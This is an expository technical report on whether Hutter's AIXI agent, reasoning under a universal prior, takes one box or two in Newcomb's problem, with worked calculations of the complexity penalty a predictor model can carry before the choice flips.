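# Whether a universal prior leads an agent to one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem

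## Newcomb's problem, the universal prior and AIXI

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory in which an agent chooses between taking one box and taking two, after a very good forecaster has acted on a forecast of that choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis in 1969. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, gives some weight to every computable model of them (more to the simpler ones), and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

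Philosophers have mostly asked which choice in Newcomb's problem is rational. Whether AIXI takes one box or two is a narrower question, and in principle it has a definite answer, because Hutter's definition determines everything the agent does once a reference computer and a lifetime are chosen. Working out the answer is harder than it looks, because the definition doesn't mention predictors, causes, or when a box was filled, so all of that has to come from AIXI's models of its environment.

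### The choice and the two arguments

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The Predictor, a being with an excellent forecasting record, has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing.

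| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument compares the rows one column at a time. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. The agent cannot change a forecast that has already been made, so the agent should take both boxes.

The expected-value argument starts from the Predictor's record. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a small number $\varepsilon$ that is in effect the Predictor's error rate. Given one-boxing, the box is full with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so one-boxing is worth $(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1{,}000{,}000$. Given two-boxing, the box is full only if the Predictor has erred, so two-boxing is worth $1{,}000 + \varepsilon\cdot 1{,}000{,}000$. With an error rate of 1%, one-boxing is worth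 $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value for any error rate below 49.95%, so the Predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance.

Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome when the agent treats the action itself as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome when the agent counts only what the action brings about. In the formulas of Everitt and colleagues the two theories differ in one factor. Write $s$ for the hidden state (box full or box empty), $a$ for the action and $e$ for what the agent then perceives:

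$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a) \qquad\text{(evidential)}$$

$$P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s) \qquad\text{(causal)}$$

Unlike the causal agent, the evidential agent treats its action as evidence about whether the box is full. If the causal agent starts at even odds that the box is full, it expects $500,000 from one-boxing and $501,000 from two-boxing, and this $1,000 gap is the same at any odds and any error rate. (One line of the paper's appendix mistakenly gives the second figure as $500,500, but a later table has the correct figure.) Philosophers lean slightly towards two-boxing. The paper cites a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

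*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes Newcomb's problem as a conflict between the principle of dominance and the principle of expected-utility maximisation. It also stipulates that the agent knows all aspects of the scenario, which most tellings leave implicit. AIXI does not meet that condition, because it has to infer whatever it believes about the Predictor from the observations and rewards it receives.

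Everitt and colleagues also discuss the statistician Leonard Savage's older framework, in which the agent has a probability distribution $P_a$ over outcomes for each action $a$ and picks the action with the best average outcome. They hold that this framework can't properly formalise Newcomb's problem, because it isn't clear what $P_a$ should be. The agent one-boxes if $P_a$ is the evidential distribution and two-boxes if it is the causal one. AIXI is an agent of this kind, since it has a distribution over percepts for each action and maximises average reward. Its distribution comes from a prior over programs, so its choice depends on which $P_a$ that prior supplies.

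### The universal prior

The prior goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. Fix a universal machine, meaning a reference computer that can run any program that any computer can run. A hypothesis about the data is then a program for this machine, a finite string of bits which makes the machine print a sequence. A program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so that each extra bit halves the weight. As Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains, this amounts to feeding the machine fair coin flips and asking how probable it is that the output begins in a given way. The universal prior for data that begin with $x$ is

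$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is the universal machine and $x*$ stands for $x$ followed by anything at all.

The agent learns by deleting every program whose output contradicts the data and then rescaling the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. Three invented programs are enough to illustrate this.

| Program | Length | Output | Weight | Share at the start | Share after "0" | Share after "001" |
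|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 bits | 000000… | 1/32 | 0.73 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 7 bits | 001001… | 1/128 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | 8 bits | 111111… | 1/256 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The first 0 rules out C. A second 0 changes nothing, because A and B both print it. For the third symbol, A prints 0 and B prints 1, so the agent expects another 0 with probability 0.8. If the third symbol is 1, it rules out A, and B, which started with less than a fifth of the weight, holds all of it.

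A and B stay at odds of 4 to 1 for as long as both fit the data, because data can only eliminate deterministic programs, not shift weight between those that still fit. The odds between the remaining programs therefore depend entirely on the complexity penalty, which is the number of extra bits one program needs compared with a rival. Two extra bits reduce a program's relative weight by a factor of 4, and ten bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Considering only deterministic programs loses nothing, since noisy worlds are mixtures of deterministic ones. A hypothesis that includes a coin toss corresponds to many programs, each with its own sequence of tosses written in, and the hypothesis gradually loses its share of the total weight as data eliminate those programs.

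Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine changes them by at most a constant, which Hutter treats as a slight dependence, and this is fair for long stretches of data. Solomonoff proved that if some computable distribution $\mu$ generates the data, the expected squared errors of the universal prior, summed over all time, total at most about $\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. This total is finite, so the errors must converge to zero. But the error in any one prediction can still be large, and Newcomb's problem in its usual form is a single choice. A difference of a few bits in program length may well matter there, and changing the machine may give that advantage to a different program.

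### The AIXI equation

Prediction alone does not choose anything. AIXI adds actions and rewards to the scheme. It lives through cycles numbered 1 to $m$. In cycle $k$ it outputs an action $a_k$ and then receives a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. The hypotheses are now environment programs: programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce its observations and rewards. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. With $a_{1:m}$ for all the actions of a lifetime and $e_{1:m}$ for all its percepts, the line amounts to

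$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i\Big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- The last sum runs over environment programs $q$. $U(q,a_{1:m})$ is what the universal machine prints when it runs $q$ on a whole lifetime of actions. The sum collects every program that prints one particular lifetime of observations and rewards, and adds up the weights. Cycles before $k$ have already happened, so any program that contradicts the real history contributes nothing.
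- The square bracket is the reward still to come in that imagined lifetime, from the present cycle to the last.
- The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs average over what the agent does not control and maximise over what it does. They have to alternate in the order of the cycles, because a later action may depend on an earlier percept.
- The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action at the top of this tree, which the agent then performs.

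AIXI takes the action that yields the most reward on average over all programs that fit the past, weighting each program of length $\ell$ by $2^{-\ell}$ and assuming it will choose optimally later on.

For the last decision of a lifetime all this shrinks to something one can calculate by hand. Let $Q_k$ be the set of environment programs that have survived the history, and let $r(q,a)$ be the reward that program $q$ prints when the machine feeds it action $a$. Then

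$$a_k=\arg\max_a\sum_{q\in Q_k}2^{-\ell(q)}\,r(q,a).$$

Neither the set $Q_k$ nor the weights depend on $a$. AIXI feeds "left" into every surviving program and adds up the weighted rewards, then does the same for "right" with the same programs and weights, so it learns nothing about the world by considering an action. Hutter leaves the renormalisation out of the formula because the total weight of the surviving programs is the same for every course of action, so dividing by it can't change which one scores highest.

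Suppose two programs are consistent with everything AIXI has observed, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their shares of the total weight are 0.8 and 0.2. The shorter program prints a reward of 1 for "left" and 0 for "right"; the longer one prints 0 for "left" and 3 for "right". The expected reward is 0.8 for going left and 0.6 for going right, so AIXI goes left. If the longer program printed 5 for "right" instead, the expected reward for going right would be 1.0, and AIXI would go right even though its beliefs had not changed. A program with a small share can therefore decide the choice if the rewards it predicts for the two actions differ enough. This matters in Newcomb's problem, where one box may hold a thousand times as much as the other.

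Nobody can run AIXI. Hutter calls its actions limit-computable, which means that an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but in general it gives no signal when it has settled. AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers, so no environment program can contain it. This is a problem when the environment includes a being that predicts AIXI.

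### What a percept may depend on

The programs receive the agent's actions one at a time, although the equation seems to give them the entire lifetime of actions at once. Hutter pictures agent and environment as two machines that share a pair of one-way tapes. In each cycle the agent writes its action, the environment reads the action and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept. A machine cannot read a symbol before the other machine has written it, so the percept $e_k$ may depend on the actions $a_1,\dots,a_k$ but not on later ones. This is the chronological condition. It requires the probability of the percepts up to now to be the same whichever action comes next.

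The condition restricts only the order in which a program reads and writes. It does not restrict what the program does internally before it writes $e_k$, or the dates we would assign to the events it computes.

### Two ways to set up the prior

AIXI's prior treats actions as given. One could also let the programs take no input and print the complete record, with the agent's actions in it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out both versions. The action-input prior, which AIXI uses, is

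$$\xi^{AI}(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})\;\asymp\sum_{q\,:\,U^C(q,\,a_{1:k})=e_{1:k}}2^{-\ell(q)},$$

and the joint prior is

$$\xi_U(a_1e_1\dots a_ke_k)\;\asymp\sum_{q\,:\,U(q)=a_1e_1\dots a_ke_k*}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here $e_{1:k}$ and $a_{1:k}$ are the percepts and actions of cycles 1 to $k$. The double bar separates the percepts, which the prior predicts, from the actions, which it takes as given. $U^C$ is a universal machine that satisfies the chronological condition, and $\asymp$ means "equal up to a constant factor". The official definitions are weighted sums over a class of probability-like functions, and the program sums match them to within such a factor. The two priors differ in whether the programs predict the actions.

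Wyeth and Hutter compare the original AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is computing the player. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast by calling a hypothesis that leaves the agent out an "environment" and one that covers the agent and its surroundings together a "universe". Below, AIXI means the agent with the action-input prior unless the joint prior is named.

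### The boxes as actions and percepts

To apply AIXI to Newcomb's problem, one has to write the problem as a sequence of actions and percepts. Everitt and colleagues do this for their own agents, using two actions, four possible outcomes (one for each cell of the payoff table) and a hidden state for the content of the box. AIXI's equation has no term for a hidden state. If the content exists before the choice, it is part of the internal workings of a program, and the agent learns it only from a percept. The opaque and transparent versions of the problem differ in when that percept arrives.

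| | Percept before the choice, $e_{k-1}$ | Action, $a_k$ | Percept after the choice, $e_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box | The rules, $1,000 in the clear box, a closed box | One box or two | Content of the closed box; payoff |
| Transparent box | The rules, $1,000 in one box, and the other box visibly full or visibly empty | One box or two | Payoff |

When the box is opaque, its content enters the record in $e_k$, after the action. The chronological condition allows $e_k$ to depend on $a_k$, so an environment program may read the action and compute the content to match it, giving a million for "one box" and nothing for "two boxes", even though in the story the Predictor filled the box yesterday. The condition allows both this action-reading program and a fixed-content program, in which the box is full or empty regardless of the action. If both kinds agree with everything the agent has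 perceived before the choice, both are in $Q_k$ and only their lengths determine the odds between them.

The action-reading program may have the causation backwards, but its weight under the prior depends only on its length and its agreement with the percepts, so a mistake about causes matters only if it affects one of those. Everitt and colleagues show something similar in decision theory. Averaging out a model's hidden state leaves every probability of an action or a percept unchanged, and the evidential agent's choice stays the same. The causal agent's choice changes wherever it used to differ from the evidential agent's, so in Newcomb's problem the causal agent starts to one-box, even though no sequence of actions and percepts could distinguish the new model from the old one. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the modeller must decide what belongs in the hidden state, and that a general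 principle for deciding it is an open question. AIXI has no modeller to make that decision, and its prior depends instead on program lengths, which nobody chose with causes in mind.

With a transparent box, the content is already in $e_{k-1}$. The agent has not yet written $a_k$, so no program can compute the content by reading it. If the agent sees a million, it deletes every program in which the box looks empty, and all the survivors have the money in view before the action arrives. A program may still tie the content to the choice by another route, by working out ahead of time what the agent is going to do, but it can't copy the answer from its input. (Nothing forbids a program in which the million vanishes when the agent reaches for the second box. Such a program is lawful, since the vanishing comes after the action, though it is not a model of the story anyone told.)

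The timing matters a lot even for an agent that favours one-boxing. Everitt and colleagues let their agents decide first whether to look into the opaque box. If the predictor's error rate is 1%, an evidential agent that updates only on the action it is about to perform values not looking and then one-boxing at $990,000. Once it has looked and seen the million, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 to it and two-boxing $1,001,000, because its action no longer gives it evidence about what the box contains. It would therefore two-box after looking, whatever it saw. This makes looking worth only $501,000 to the agent, so it chooses not to look.

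## How much weight a predictor model needs to change the choice

When the box is opaque and the choice is the last of AIXI's lifetime, all that matters about a surviving environment program is the reward it prints for each action. Feed one of these programs "one box", then feed the same program "two boxes". The opaque box comes out full or empty each time, which gives four possible results for the pair of runs and sorts the programs into four families. (A program in which the boxes catch fire fits none of them, but an experienced agent should give such programs next to no weight.)

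| Family | Share of the weight | Reward for one-boxing | Reward for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always full | $f$ | $M$ | $M+K$ |
| Always empty | $e$ | $0$ | $K$ |
| Full exactly when the agent one-boxes | $a$ | $M$ | $K$ |
| Full exactly when the agent two-boxes | $b$ | $0$ | $M+K$ |

Here $M$ is the $1,000,000, $K$ is the $1,000 (not the complexity $K(\mu)$ from earlier), and the four shares add up to 1. The first two families consist of fixed-content programs. The other two consist of action-reading programs, "matching" ones behind $a$ and "contrary" ones behind $b$. People who argued about AIXI online in 2014 used only the first three families, and so tacitly assumed that contrary programs have negligible weight.

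Multiplying each reward by its share and adding up gives the two expected values:

$$V(\text{one box})=M(f+a),\qquad V(\text{two boxes})=M(f+b)+K.$$

The $K$ stands alone because a two-boxer collects the $1,000 in every family. Subtracting, AIXI one-boxes exactly when

$$a-b>\frac{K}{M}=0.001.$$

This threshold and the bit counts derived from it below are original arithmetic on Hutter's equation, not results from the literature.

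The fixed-content shares, $f$ and $e$, drop out of the comparison. Suppose $a=0.002$ and $b=0$. If AIXI is fairly sure that the box is full ($f=0.9$, $e=0.098$), one-boxing is worth $902,000 and two-boxing $901,000. If it is fairly sure that the box is empty ($f=0.1$, $e=0.898$), the figures are $102,000 and $101,000. One-boxing is worth $1,000 more in both cases, so AIXI one-boxes. The fixed-content programs therefore affect the choice only by reducing the weight left for the other programs. If they hold 99.95% of the total, $a$ can be at most 0.0005 and AIXI two-boxes.

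This condition looks like the one in evidential decision theory, which, according to *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009), advises one-boxing once a full box is sufficiently more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. For AIXI those probabilities are $f+a$ and $f+b$, and "sufficiently" means by more than 0.001. But AIXI uses the same four shares for both actions, so the difference doesn't come from treating its action as evidence. Causal decision theorists also use weights that don't depend on the action, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis as insisting on them. A causal agent who knows how the problem is set up gives no credence to hypotheses in which its choice settles what is in the box, so $a$ and $b$ are both zero and it two-boxes. AIXI does the same kind of calculation but hasn't been told to rule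 those hypotheses out.

### The threshold in bits

Under a prior that halves a program's weight with every extra bit, a share of one thousandth corresponds to a difference of only about ten bits in program length.

Assume for now that $b$ is negligible, and suppose the matching programs as a family trail the fixed-content programs by $d$ bits, so that they have $2^{-d}$ times as much weight. Their share of the total is then $a=1/(2^d+1)$. This exceeds $K/M$ when

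$$d<\log_2\!\Big(\frac{M}{K}-1\Big)=\log_2 999\approx 9.96.$$

| Complexity penalty $d$ | Share $a$ | Expected gain from matching programs, $Ma$ | Advantage of one-boxing, $Ma-K$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1/33 | $30,303 | +$29,303 | One box |
| 9 bits | 1/513 | $1,949 | +$949 | One box |
| 10 bits | 1/1,025 | $976 | −$24 | Two boxes |
| 20 bits | 1/1,048,577 | $0.95 | −$999.05 | Two boxes |

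With a 5-bit penalty, AIXI is 97% sure that its action doesn't affect what is in the box, but it one-boxes because the remaining 3% chance is worth thirty times the $1,000 in the clear box. With a 20-bit penalty, that chance is worth only 95 cents, so AIXI takes the $1,000. Much of the disagreement about AIXI is over which of these cases is closer to the truth. One side thinks that giving a Predictor access to the action input takes many extra bits because it is an exception to otherwise ordinary physics, while the other thinks it takes very few because the action is already on the input tape.

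The penalty $d$ compares the total weights of whole families, not just their shortest programs. Suppose each family gets nearly all its weight from its shortest program, and the shortest always-full and always-empty programs are equally long. Together they weigh twice as much as either one, so a matching program can decide the choice only if it is at most about 9 bits longer than either one. A family that contains many programs of similar length also weighs more than its shortest program alone.

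The choice of universal machine is a bigger worry because it can easily shift program lengths by more than ten bits. If the shift is the same for both families, their relative weight doesn't change. But if one machine has a short instruction for copying an input bit into the world and another doesn't, two versions of AIXI that use these machines can choose differently after the same history.

We can't assume that $b$ is negligible before AIXI has any evidence about the Predictor. A programmer can turn a matching program into a contrary one by swapping the two results of a single test, so the two programs should be about equally long. $a$ and $b$ should therefore be roughly equal at first, and their effects on the choice cancel. If $a=b=0.4$ and $f=e=0.1$, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. AIXI two-boxes even though 80% of the weight belongs to programs in which its action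 determines the content of the box, because it can't tell which action fills the box. For AIXI to one-box, something in the history has to favour the matching programs, such as a convincing statement of the rules or a series of earlier rounds. The evidence needn't be overwhelming, because even if $b$ is still half as large as $a$, the tolerable penalty only falls from about 10 bits to about 9.

### Other payoffs and imperfect predictors

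Suppose the opaque box holds $2,000 instead of a million, so that $M/K=2$. The threshold rises to 0.5 and the tolerable penalty falls to $\log_2 1=0$ bits, so the matching programs must outweigh all the fixed-content programs combined. The 5-bit penalty that was harmless before now leads to two-boxing, since a 1/33 chance of $2,000 is worth only about $61. When the prize is large, each doubling raises the tolerable penalty by roughly one bit. With the 20-bit penalty, the agent one-boxes only if the opaque box holds more than $1,048,577,000.

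Only the ratio of the opaque box's reward to the clear box's reward matters. Hutter assumes that rewards are nonnegative and have a fixed maximum, so a designer who wants a very large ratio eventually has to reduce the clear box's reward instead of increasing the opaque box's.

So far the matching programs have described a Predictor that never errs. Neal defines the Predictor's accuracy as the probability of a correct forecast, and takes it to be the same for people who one-box and people who two-box. Write $p$ for this accuracy and let $a$ now be the total weight of a hypothesis on which the Predictor has it. For AIXI such a hypothesis is a bundle of deterministic programs, each with a hit or a miss already written in for the present round. A fraction $p$ of the bundle behaves like the matching programs and a fraction $1-p$ like the contrary ones. With no other contrary programs around,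 the difference between the two is $pa-(1-p)a$, and AIXI one-boxes when

$$a(2p-1)>\frac{K}{M}.$$

The tolerable penalty becomes $\log_2\big((2p-1)M/K-1\big)$ bits.

| Accuracy $p$ | $M/K=2$ | $M/K=1{,}000$ | $M/K=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits | 9.96 bits | 19.93 bits |
| 99% | −0.06 bits | 9.94 bits | 19.90 bits |
| 75% | Never one-boxes | 8.96 bits | 18.93 bits |
| 51% | Never one-boxes | 4.25 bits | 14.29 bits |

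A negative entry means the hypothesis has to outweigh the fixed-content programs. With the usual payoffs, a fall in accuracy from 100% to 75% lowers the entry by only one bit. Accuracy makes a large difference only near chance, or when the prize is small. If the hypothesis has all the weight, the condition reduces to $p>0.5005$, the same limit as the 49.95% error rate in the expected-value argument.

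Neal argues that a moderately accurate Predictor could exist today by using statistical patterns in people's choices, and he recommends taking two boxes in such cases. He recommends taking one box only when prediction is nearly perfect. He believes this would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, so she could not tell whether she was the simulated person or the real one. AIXI does not switch in this way at high accuracy. Raising accuracy from 99% to 100% changes its tolerable penalty by about 0.03 bits, and a simulation would affect AIXI only by changing which programs have the weight.

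A Predictor can also have high overall accuracy and still give an agent no reason to one-box. If the Predictor is right with probability $p_1$ about one-boxers and $p_2$ about two-boxers, the factor $2p-1$ becomes $p_1+p_2-1$. In a population where 99% of people two-box, an always-empty program, which forecasts two-boxing every time, is right 99% of the time. But $p_1=0$ and $p_2=1$, so the factor is zero. Neal discusses a similar complaint by the philosopher Isaac Levi, that high overall accuracy doesn't imply high accuracy for each choice, and answers it by requiring equal accuracy for the two groups. AIXI can't impose that requirement, so it has to learn from its percepts whether the Predictor ever fills a box for a one-boxer.

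In Hoang (2020), *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, the answer depends on what the player believes the Predictor knows. The Predictor uses its data to estimate the probability $\omega$ that the player will one-box, and fills the box with probability $\omega$. If the player believes that the Predictor knows no more about her than she does, $\omega$ is the same whichever action she considers. In the terms used here, $f=\omega$, $e=1-\omega$ and $a=b=0$, so two-boxing wins. If she believes that the Predictor's extra data almost determine her choice, she expects $\omega$ to be near 1 if she one-boxes and near 0 if she two-boxes, so one-boxing wins. The two choices are equally good when the expected values of $\omega$ differ by $K/M$. Unlike AIXI, Hoang's player conditions on her own action. AIXI would expect the same difference in $\omega$ only if the weight were on programs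 that read the action.

### Which models remain true once the agent acts on them

AIXI's choice depends on how the weight is shared among the families of models, and a good Predictor will have forecast that choice. We call a model of the box self-consistent if it is still true after AIXI has acted on it. To test each family for this, we assume the Predictor forecasts AIXI correctly and give each family all the weight in turn.

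| Model with all the weight | AIXI's choice | What the Predictor has done | Is the model true? | Expected payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always full | Two boxes | Left the box empty | No | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Always empty | Two boxes | Left the box empty | Yes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Full exactly when the agent one-boxes | One box | Filled the box | Yes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
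| Full exactly when the agent two-boxes | Two boxes | Left the box empty | No | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that is certain the opaque box is full takes both boxes. A reliable Predictor would have foreseen this, so the agent finds the opaque box empty. Certainty in the contrary model fails in the same way. An agent that is certain the opaque box is empty also takes both boxes, while one that is certain of the matching model takes only the opaque box. Both of these agents turn out to be right, so there are two stable outcomes, worth $1,000 and $1,000,000 respectively. Self-consistency doesn't favor either outcome, and the larger payoff doesn't make the matching model more probable.

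Hoang points out that AIXI's expected reward for an action does not depend on how likely it thinks it is to take that action. So AIXI does not reason that, because it is about to take both boxes, the Predictor must have foreseen this and the programs in which the box is always full must be wrong. It can believe that the box is probably full until it opens an empty one, provided those programs are short and agree with its past percepts.

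Hoang describes a predictor that knows the probability an agent assigns to choosing each of $n$ boxes. The predictor puts the prize in the first box whose probability is at most $1/n$. Hoang shows that any agent that knows this and is uncertain of its own choice must assign probability at least $1-1/n$ to picking a wrong box. AIXI avoids this result only because its framework contains no environment that can respond to AIXI's uncertainty about its own choice. Hoang considers this unrealistic because a real agent is part of the world, and something else in the world could analyse it.

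The table gives all the weight to one family at a time, and mixtures can behave quite differently. An agent with $e=0.99$ and $a=0.01$ is almost certain that the box is empty, but its expected payoff is $10,000 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing, so it takes one box. A reliable Predictor has foreseen this and filled the box, so the agent gets a million dollars. The always-empty model is self-consistent when it has all the weight, but here the matching programs changed the agent's choice and made the model false.

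The same effect can favor the always-full model. With $f=0.99$ and $a=0.01$, one-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 and two-boxing $991,000. The agent one-boxes, the Predictor has filled the box, and the always-full programs are correct. With $f=0.9995$ and $a=0.0005$, two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,500, so the agent takes both boxes but gets only $1,000.

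## The case that simple predictor models lead to two-boxing

AIXI takes both boxes if action-reading programs hold less than about a thousandth of the weight, so anyone who expects it to two-box has to explain why these programs would have so little weight. The fullest explanation comes from the 2014 online discussion. The participant who argued hardest for it would personally take one box, and thought that AIXI's two-boxing exposed a flaw in its design.

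### AIXI as a causal decision theorist

An older, much shorter argument is that AIXI takes both boxes because it is a causal decision theorist, and causal decision theorists take both boxes. The premise that AIXI is a causal decision theorist came up in an earlier online discussion of Newcomb's problem. Someone remarked that nobody could implement causal decision theory because its theorists had never agreed on the details, and someone else offered AIXI as a counterexample, since Hutter's equation specifies everything.

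AIXI resembles a causal agent in that its weights don't depend on the action it is considering. Nothing inside an environment program causes the action, which comes from outside, like an experimenter's intervention. The chronological condition also stops an action from affecting earlier percepts, which resembles a rule that causes come before effects. On this view, the main difference is that a causal agent has to be told how the world works, whereas AIXI learns this for itself.

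But calling AIXI causal doesn't settle how many boxes it takes. Causal decision theory uses two probability functions, one for learning from evidence and one for evaluating actions, and its theorists disagree about how to define the second. The person who replied to the suggestion about AIXI granted that it might fit the theory, but noted that the theory also includes evidential decision theory if the same function is used for both purposes. If AIXI counts as causal, its causal probabilities are whatever its programs print for each action, so it would still one-box if it believed a matching program.

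The chronological condition doesn't close this gap, because it restricts only percepts, and the contents of the closed box aren't a percept yet. The participant who had called the condition an assumption of forward causality later granted that it applies to AIXI's "subjective past", not the actual past.

Someone on the one-boxing side suggested making AIXI causal by excluding every program that reads an action before printing the observation for that cycle. If we apply this rule to the whole percept, it removes too much, because the percept includes the reward. In the last cycle of a lifetime, no surviving program could give a higher reward for taking two boxes than for taking one. A narrower rule would have to mention the content of the box, but nothing in an environment program identifies which part of its workings is the content. Whether AIXI behaves like a causal agent therefore still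 depends on how much weight the action-reading programs have.

### Programs that resemble physics

The main 2014 argument doesn't use the label and is about which programs an experienced AIXI would believe. When we pose Newcomb's problem to a person, we assume they understand the language, know how boxes and money behave, and have good evidence about the Predictor. It would be unfair to deny AIXI the same background, so the argument assumes that AIXI has watched the world for a long time and has discarded every program that gets ordinary things wrong.

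The surviving programs should mostly resemble physics. The earlier online discussion describes how such a program might work. It starts with a short program $P$ that computes the history of the universe from its laws. AIXI's hypotheses must accept actions and return percepts, so $P$ needs two additions. One overwrites the signal on the output wire of AIXI's robot with the action $a_k$, and the other reads the percept off the robot's input wire. Everything else in the simulated universe follows the laws in $P$.

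When this program simulates Newcomb's problem, the Predictor studies the robot, predicts what it will do, and either puts the money in the box or doesn't. The next day, the action arrives at the output wire and moves the robot's arm. If we run the program once with "one box" as the action and once with "two boxes", the two runs are identical until the signal on the wire changes. The Predictor has already closed the box by then, so the content is the same in both runs. This makes the program a fixed-content program, however accurate the Predictor is and whatever method it uses.

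To turn a program that simulates the Predictor's usual reasoning into an action-reading program, a programmer has to add an exception. When the Predictor faces AIXI's robot, the program must skip that reasoning and look up an entry on the action tape instead. The programmer has to specify that the Predictor has access to the tape, though nobody else in the simulated world does, and which of all AIXI's actions to look up. The extra code adds bits to the program without helping to explain any percept that AIXI has received so far.

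A program in which the Predictor looks up the answer doesn't recover the bits by leaving out the Predictor's thinking, because it still has to account for AIXI's other observations. AIXI has seen the Predictor walk in and explain the rules, and it may know that the Predictor has forecast other people's choices correctly. A bare rule that the Predictor is always right wouldn't account for the walking and talking, and if the Predictor is right only 99% of the time, the rule needs more code for the errors.

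The exception must also have no observable effect until AIXI has chosen. In ordinary physics, a Predictor that has just put a million dollars in the box might look or talk a little differently afterward. If the content depends on $a_k$ and the Predictor's manner depends on the content, then a percept before the choice depends on $a_k$, which the chronological condition forbids. The program has to break that link somehow. A participant on the one-boxing side replied that the problem already stipulates an opaque box, so keeping the content hidden adds nothing to the program's length. The answer was that every program already includes opacity as part of ordinary physics, but ordinary physics does not include an action that the Predictor can read in advance and that leaves no trace anywhere AIXI could look.

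### How large the penalty is

Nobody in the discussion calculated how many bits the exception would take. The only figure was a guess of under a hundred, from someone arguing for one-boxing. That range includes values on both sides of the 10-bit threshold, so a calculation, original to this report, is worth trying.

Suppose the program identifies the relevant action by its number. Picking one cycle from the first million takes about 20 bits, already twice the tolerable penalty. If AIXI has met the Predictor several times, the program needs several numbers. The participant who argued for two-boxing gave the example of actions 5, 67, 166, 190 and 222. There are 4,294,249,674 ways to choose five cycles from the first 222, so the list takes about 32 bits, a penalty that reduces a million dollars to about a fortieth of a cent.

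These figures assume the clumsiest way of writing the exception. A program could instead contain a subroutine that recognises Newcomb's problem and uses whatever action follows. The two-boxing side mentioned this possibility and said only that "there is still a complexity penalty". There surely is one, but for the usual payoffs it must exceed about 10 bits to favour two-boxing, and 10 bits is very little code. The program already simulates the Predictor and has code that brings the action in from the tape. The number of bits needed to connect them depends on the universal machine and on how the program represents people and boxes. I doubt many ordinary programming languages could do it in 10 bits, but that guess doesn't establish anything about the universal prior.

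The same participant claimed that the penalty rises as AIXI learns more about the world. This is only partly right. Data can only delete deterministic programs, so experience can't make an exception take more bits than it did at the start, but it can delete the short alternatives. The lengths below are invented, and the last column ignores contrary programs.

| What AIXI has observed | Shortest fixed-content program left | Shortest matching program left | Penalty | Expected gain from matching programs |
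|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 20 bits | 20 bits | 0 bits | $500,000 |
| Enough to delete everything cruder than physics | 500 bits | 540 bits | 40 bits | Under a ten-thousandth of a cent |
| Many more years of the same world | 9,000 bits | 9,040 bits | 40 bits | Under a ten-thousandth of a cent |

Before it has any experience, AIXI can give substantial weight to a crude program in which the last action simply determines the reward. Such a program doesn't model boxes or people, and ordinary experience soon contradicts it. After that, a program that still links the action to the reward must contain the whole of physics plus the exception, so the penalty jumps to the number of bits needed to specify the exception and then stops rising. In a noisy world, programs keep getting longer because they have to encode chance events, but those with and without the exception grow by the same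 amount. Experience therefore pushes AIXI towards two-boxing only up to a limit. Whether that limit exceeds 10 bits depends on the exception and the universal machine, and more experience of ordinary objects won't change it.

### The missing common cause

In the true account of AIXI's encounter with the Predictor, the forecast and the choice both follow from the AIXI equation, and neither causes the other. The Predictor makes its forecast by reasoning about the equation, and the robot's action is the equation's output. The equation is therefore a common cause, in the loose sense in which a mathematical formula can be a cause.

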